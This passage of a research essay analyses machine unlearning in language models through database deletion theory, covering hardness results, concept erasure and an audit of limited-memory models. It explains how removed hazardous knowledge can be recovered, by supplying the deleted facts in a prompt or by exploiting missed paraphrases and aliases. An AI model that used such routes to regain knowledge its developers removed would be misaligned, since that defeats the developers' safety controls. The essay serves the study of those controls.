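TOFU comes closest to counting the losses that matter, because its reference model is trained on every author except the forgotten ones. This shows that one group can be learned without the other, so losses on the retained authors are avoidable in principle. The comparison works because the authors are unrelated. For hazardous biology, the equivalent would be a model trained from scratch on filtered text. It would show an achievable level of damage, but not the lowest possible, since filters also remove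 harmless documents.

Invented facts with known rules, such as Wu and colleagues' fictional families, would allow a more exact comparison. A solver could calculate the minimum number of answers that must be lost to block a target, and researchers could subtract that number from the losses they measure in a model trained on the same facts. The remainder would be damage that wasn't logically necessary to block the target.

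## Do the hardness results carry over to a language model?

To apply a theorem about deletion propagation to a language model, someone would have to show that the model resembles a database closely enough for the proof to hold. These proofs rely on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Its role in the theory |
|---|---|
| The source either contains a fact or doesn't | Each fact requires a yes-or-no choice |
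| The owner can delete any fact without changing the others | The damage depends only on which facts go |
| A fixed, known query produces the answers | The query determines the witnesses, and so whether the problem is easy or hard |
| Deletions never create new answers | Damage is simply the number of answers lost |

None of these assumptions holds fully for an ordinary language model.

### Half-deleted facts

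Wei and colleagues, who attach a confidence level to each fact, define unlearning with a judge function *f*, which scores how strongly a set of facts supports the target. Unlearning succeeds if

*f*(G, *e*) ≤ γ

where G is everything the model still knows, *e* is the target and γ is the highest score the developer will accept. Deep unlearning is the special case in which fixed rules either produce the target or don't.

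Allowing degrees of confidence can make a hard problem easy. In the original choir, every way of keeping Ana from the budget also removed some other access. Now suppose each fact has a confidence from 0 to 1, a route is as strong as the product of its facts, and an answer is as strong as its best route. Lowering Ana's two memberships and the two budget permissions from 1 to 0.5 reduces her access to the budget to 0.25, but reduces her access to the songbook and Ben's access to the budget only to 0.5. If people ignore answers below 0.4, Ana loses access to the budget and every other answer survives. The same method works for every choir built from a logic puzzle, whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

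Half-deleting facts can fail if weak clues add up. If the routes count as independent evidence, Ana's eight routes at 0.25 give a combined confidence of 0.90, while a member's three routes at 0.5 give 0.88. Ana's access would then be stronger than the access the choir wants to keep. Wei and colleagues found that weak clues help a judge infer a target, so half-deleting facts in a real model is risky.

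It is also unclear which measure of a model's confidence to lower. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can express uncertainty in words or through the probabilities it gives to the next word. They also ask whether a model has a single set of beliefs, since it may express different people's beliefs in different contexts.

### What deleting a belief leaves behind

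Because facts share parameters, removing one usually disturbs others. Even a removal that disturbs no other facts does not settle what the model should believe afterwards. Hase and colleagues connect this problem to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational person should respond to new information. Under a classical theory from 1985, a person should give up the least explanatory and informative beliefs, which resembles deletion propagation. Philosophers have never agreed on a standard for choosing those beliefs.

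If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one. A database would return nothing after the address was deleted, but a language model may give a false address, so the damage can include new errors as well as lost answers.

Hase and colleagues also measured how well edits spread to related facts. They trained a model on sentences generated from a public knowledge base, then edited some of its facts. The model's probabilities consistently diverged from those of an ideal reasoner given the same information.

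### Rules that change with the model

Nobody can write down the query that a language model computes, and experiments with two-step questions suggest that its rules are irregular. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts without writing out any steps. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real, whereas a database join would handle both cases the same way.

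The ability to combine facts without writing out the steps also varies between models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. When answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, which was better than the newer Opus 4.5.

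*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found almost no such ability in models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, linked three other people to them by saying who was born in the same year as whom, and asked for a birth year. No model reliably beat guessing, although some reached about 50% in the easiest version. Every model scored at least 99% on the one-step version of the test.

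If a model can use more rules as it becomes more capable, a deletion that is sufficient today may fail later. But a better reasoner can also find more routes to harmless answers, just as Ben gained a second route to the budget by joining the committee, so better reasoning could raise or lower the minimum collateral damage. Developers removing hazardous knowledge should plan for the strongest reasoner available to users, because users can collect facts from one model and give them to another.

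### Facts that come back in the prompt

A database owner controls what the tables contain, but a language model's user can add facts in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *UnUnlearning* with a model with knowledge of six features: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops.

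Suppose the developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The six features remain because the model needs them for cats and zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. Training the model from scratch on data without tigers wouldn't prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers.

In database terms, let D be the source, T the deleted facts and P the facts a user adds. The deletion has to keep the target *t* out of Q((D \ T) ∪ P) for every P that users could plausibly supply. If P could be anything, no deletion would work, because the user could type in the target itself, though such a user would already know the answer.

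The developer therefore needs to consider only the supporting facts that a dangerous user is likely to have, such as Camila's marriage in the family example, and delete at least one other fact from each witness. If the user has every fact in a witness, no deletion can prevent them from deriving the target.

Putting a deleted tuple back into a database always restores the answers that depend on it. Supplying removed knowledge to a language model is less reliable. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods can impair a model's ability to use removed knowledge even when the prompt supplies it. A developer might welcome this for hazardous knowledge, but it would harm someone who pastes in a harmless document and asks for help with it.

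### Worst cases and actual cases

If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some inputs. But a developer has one model and a limited list of targets, and a hardness theorem doesn't establish whether that particular case is difficult, because it describes how the work grows over an infinite family of inputs. For any one database and target, a program that just prints the best deletion would be fast, although somebody would still have to find that deletion to write the program.

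Makhija and Gatterbauer note that algorithms can perform better in practice than worst-case analysis suggests, and their experiments with integer programs support this.

The theorem about lossless deletion also sets a very high standard. In a choir built from a logic puzzle, suppose a coin toss for each group decides whether Ana leaves it or the group loses the budget. Each answer at risk depends on three groups and disappears only if all three tosses go the wrong way, which has a probability of one in eight. Random choices therefore save seven-eighths of these answers on average, but it is hard to determine whether the choir could have saved them all.

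Collateral damage from an unlearning method is not evidence of NP-hardness, because it can have other causes. Every possible edit might lose something worth keeping, however much computation the developer uses, as in the limit that Wang and colleagues derived for image models with overlapping concepts. Or the developer might know exactly what to remove but have no tool precise enough to remove it.

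The TOFU benchmark of invented authors appears to be an example of the second problem. The authors are unrelated, so choosing what to delete is trivial. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) compared two ways of removing 5% of the data. NPO, which changes the model's parameters, reduced the model's general ability, while deleting entries from a model that keeps its facts in an external database did not. The loss from NPO therefore doesn't show how hard it is to choose which facts to delete.

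NP-hardness is a mathematical property of a precisely defined problem, so no experiment could establish it. An experiment can show only that certain methods failed on certain inputs.

### What a perfect editor would still have to choose

Suppose a developer could remove any fact from a model without affecting the others. If users could still deduce a hazardous fact from the facts that remained, the developer would have to choose which of those supporting facts to remove too. Better editing would make the database theory more relevant, because the damage would then depend only on that choice.

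The hardness proof can be adapted to this case. One could build a choir from a logic puzzle, write each membership and permission as a sentence, and train a model until it knows them all, as Wu and colleagues did with facts about invented families. Anyone who asks the model for the memberships and permissions can then work out who can open which file. A fast procedure for finding the least damaging set of facts to remove from any such model would also quickly solve any logic puzzle of this kind.

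In this sense, hardness carries over to an ideal editor. The argument assumes that the editor removes whole facts and must handle any collection of them. It might not apply to an editor that could leave the model with partial confidence in a fact, as in the choir example.

The tiger example shows that even a perfect editor can face unavoidable losses. To block a user who supplies the definition of a tiger, the developer would have to remove one of its five features. The five options are easy to compare, but removing ears, eyes or tail would also lose the cat, and removing big or striped would also lose the zebra.

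For a single fact, these losses probably matter more than the time needed to compute the best choice, because DUMIC found few enough paths for each target that a solver could handle them easily. A whole hazardous field would involve far more choices, which would affect each other, but nobody has mapped the supporting facts for one.

### Linear concept erasure

Some removal problems don't require a difficult choice. One example is concept erasure, which removes information about a property, such as a person's gender, from a model's internal representations (the lists of numbers that stand for its inputs). *LEACE* (2023) solves this problem when the property only has to be hidden from linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

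The paper proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about the property exactly when every group has the same average representation. Many edits would achieve this, and LEACE finds the one that moves the representations the least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups, the formula can be written as

r(x) = x − *s* · (*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s*)

Here *x* is a representation, μ is the average representation, *s* is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how a representation's numbers vary together. The formula moves each representation along *s*. If the groups differ only in the first number, and that number is uncorrelated with the rest, the formula sets that number to its overall average and changes nothing else.

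This problem is easy because the edit can be any size, the requirement is a set of linear equations, and the quantity to minimize is a squared distance with a single minimum. In the choir, each choice is yes or no, and its effect depends on the other choices.

In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance, while the accuracy of profession prediction fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

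But a small change to the representations can do a lot of damage. Erasing information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. The size of the change, which LEACE minimizes, is more like the source side effect than the number of answers lost.

LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. The LEACE paper conjectures that protecting against every possible classifier, without destroying useful information, is intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. Information about the property could be encrypted in the representation, and the researchers suspect that erasing it is at least as hard as decoding it. This would be a computational obstacle, but a different one from choosing which facts to delete.

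*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method that erases a concept gradually to keep nonlinear classifiers from recovering it. The method also removes some useful information, but less when a more capable model separates its concepts better.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information could remain after a concept is erased. If a representation identifies one of 1,024 equally likely words, split evenly between two groups, it holds 10 bits of information. At most 9 bits can remain once nobody can tell which group a word came from. Pairing each word with one from the other group and replacing both with the pair's number keeps all 9. When the words aren't equally likely, finding the best way to match the groups is NP-hard, but a greedy method comes within 0.53 bits of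 the best result, so the hardness has little practical effect here.

Even linear erasure can have conflicting goals. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, but tubes are more common among patients with collapsed lungs. LEACE makes the average representation the same for patients with and without tubes. The hospital might also want these averages to match among patients with the same diagnosis.

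Take any linear score computed from the representation. If its average within each diagnosis doesn't depend on the tube, call it *m*<sub>1</sub> for patients with a collapsed lung and *m*<sub>0</sub> for the others. Across all patients, the average scores with and without a tube then differ by

β(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>)

where β is the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, minus the same share among patients without a tube. If β isn't zero, the difference disappears only when *m*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>0</sub>, and the score then carries no linear information about the diagnosis. No method can meet both requirements and keep that information.

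A variant of LEACE by He and colleagues requires equal averages only within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, and it revealed little or no more about tubes within each diagnosis than LEACE did.

None of these methods makes it easier to remove hazardous facts, because they hide a property of the inputs. Unlearning has to remove facts the model has learned and the ways someone could deduce them.

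### Limited-memory language models

Limited-memory language models keep many of their facts in an external database, so a developer can delete a fact literally. Zhao and colleagues trained such models with up to 382 million parameters:

1. A language model marks the facts in the training text and stores each one as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and August 15, 1769.
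2. During training, the new model sees these values but receives no training signal for predicting them, so it has little reason to memorize them.
3. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a lookup request, and a search program returns the value of the closest matching entry.

The database built from Wikipedia has 54.6 million entries. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the three-part entries with free text and expanded the database to about 2.2 billion entries by adding web pages. Its method also removed the target authors in TOFU without any loss of general ability.

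Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleted facts really disappear. They used Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model with its original database and with twelve small databases built for the audit. For each fact, they asked the same question with the database intact, with the fact and its known aliases deleted, and with lookups disabled as well. They ran 12,228 deletion tests using six styles of question.

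| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 46% | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under other names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Paraphrases that lead to the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

The deletion in the last row was less effective than it looks, because the model could answer only a third of the questions to begin with. Afterward, it still gave about two-fifths as many correct answers as before. In one case, the researchers deleted the entry that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. They missed a second witness, in database terms, because another entry still listed the city as the seat of government, and the model found the answer there.

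With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests. Raeesi and Roed conclude that almost all the surviving answers came from the database. But that figure may understate what the parameters contain, because a disabled lookup in the audit's example returns "unknown", which may make the model less likely to answer. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same type of model without its database, it still completed 38.5% of simple factual statements, down from 58.1% with the database. Those statements may have been easier to guess than the audit's questions.

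The audit also shows that deletion can create new answers. In another database, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital, and the model answered "New York City" because it retrieved the entry for the largest city. This may be partly due to a setting that returns the closest entry even when nothing matches well. They kept this setting throughout, so they didn't measure its effect.

They suggest deleting every entry that is similar enough to the target. This would catch more paraphrases, but it could also delete harmless neighbours, such as the entry for the largest city. They also suggest storing each fact once and pointing its aliases and paraphrases to that record. The developer could then remove the fact in all its forms with one deletion, without having to choose between similar entries.

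Neither change would prevent someone from deducing a deleted fact from several others, and the audit didn't test for such deductions. But a limited-memory model would make the database methods much easier to apply. The developer could write down likely rules of inference, run them over the entries to list the witnesses, and use a solver to choose what to delete. The list would still omit witnesses that depend on rules the developer hadn't thought of or on facts left in the parameters. Zhao and colleagues' database also covers only simple facts about named entities, so deleting entries wouldn't remove a skill or method the model had learned from its training text.
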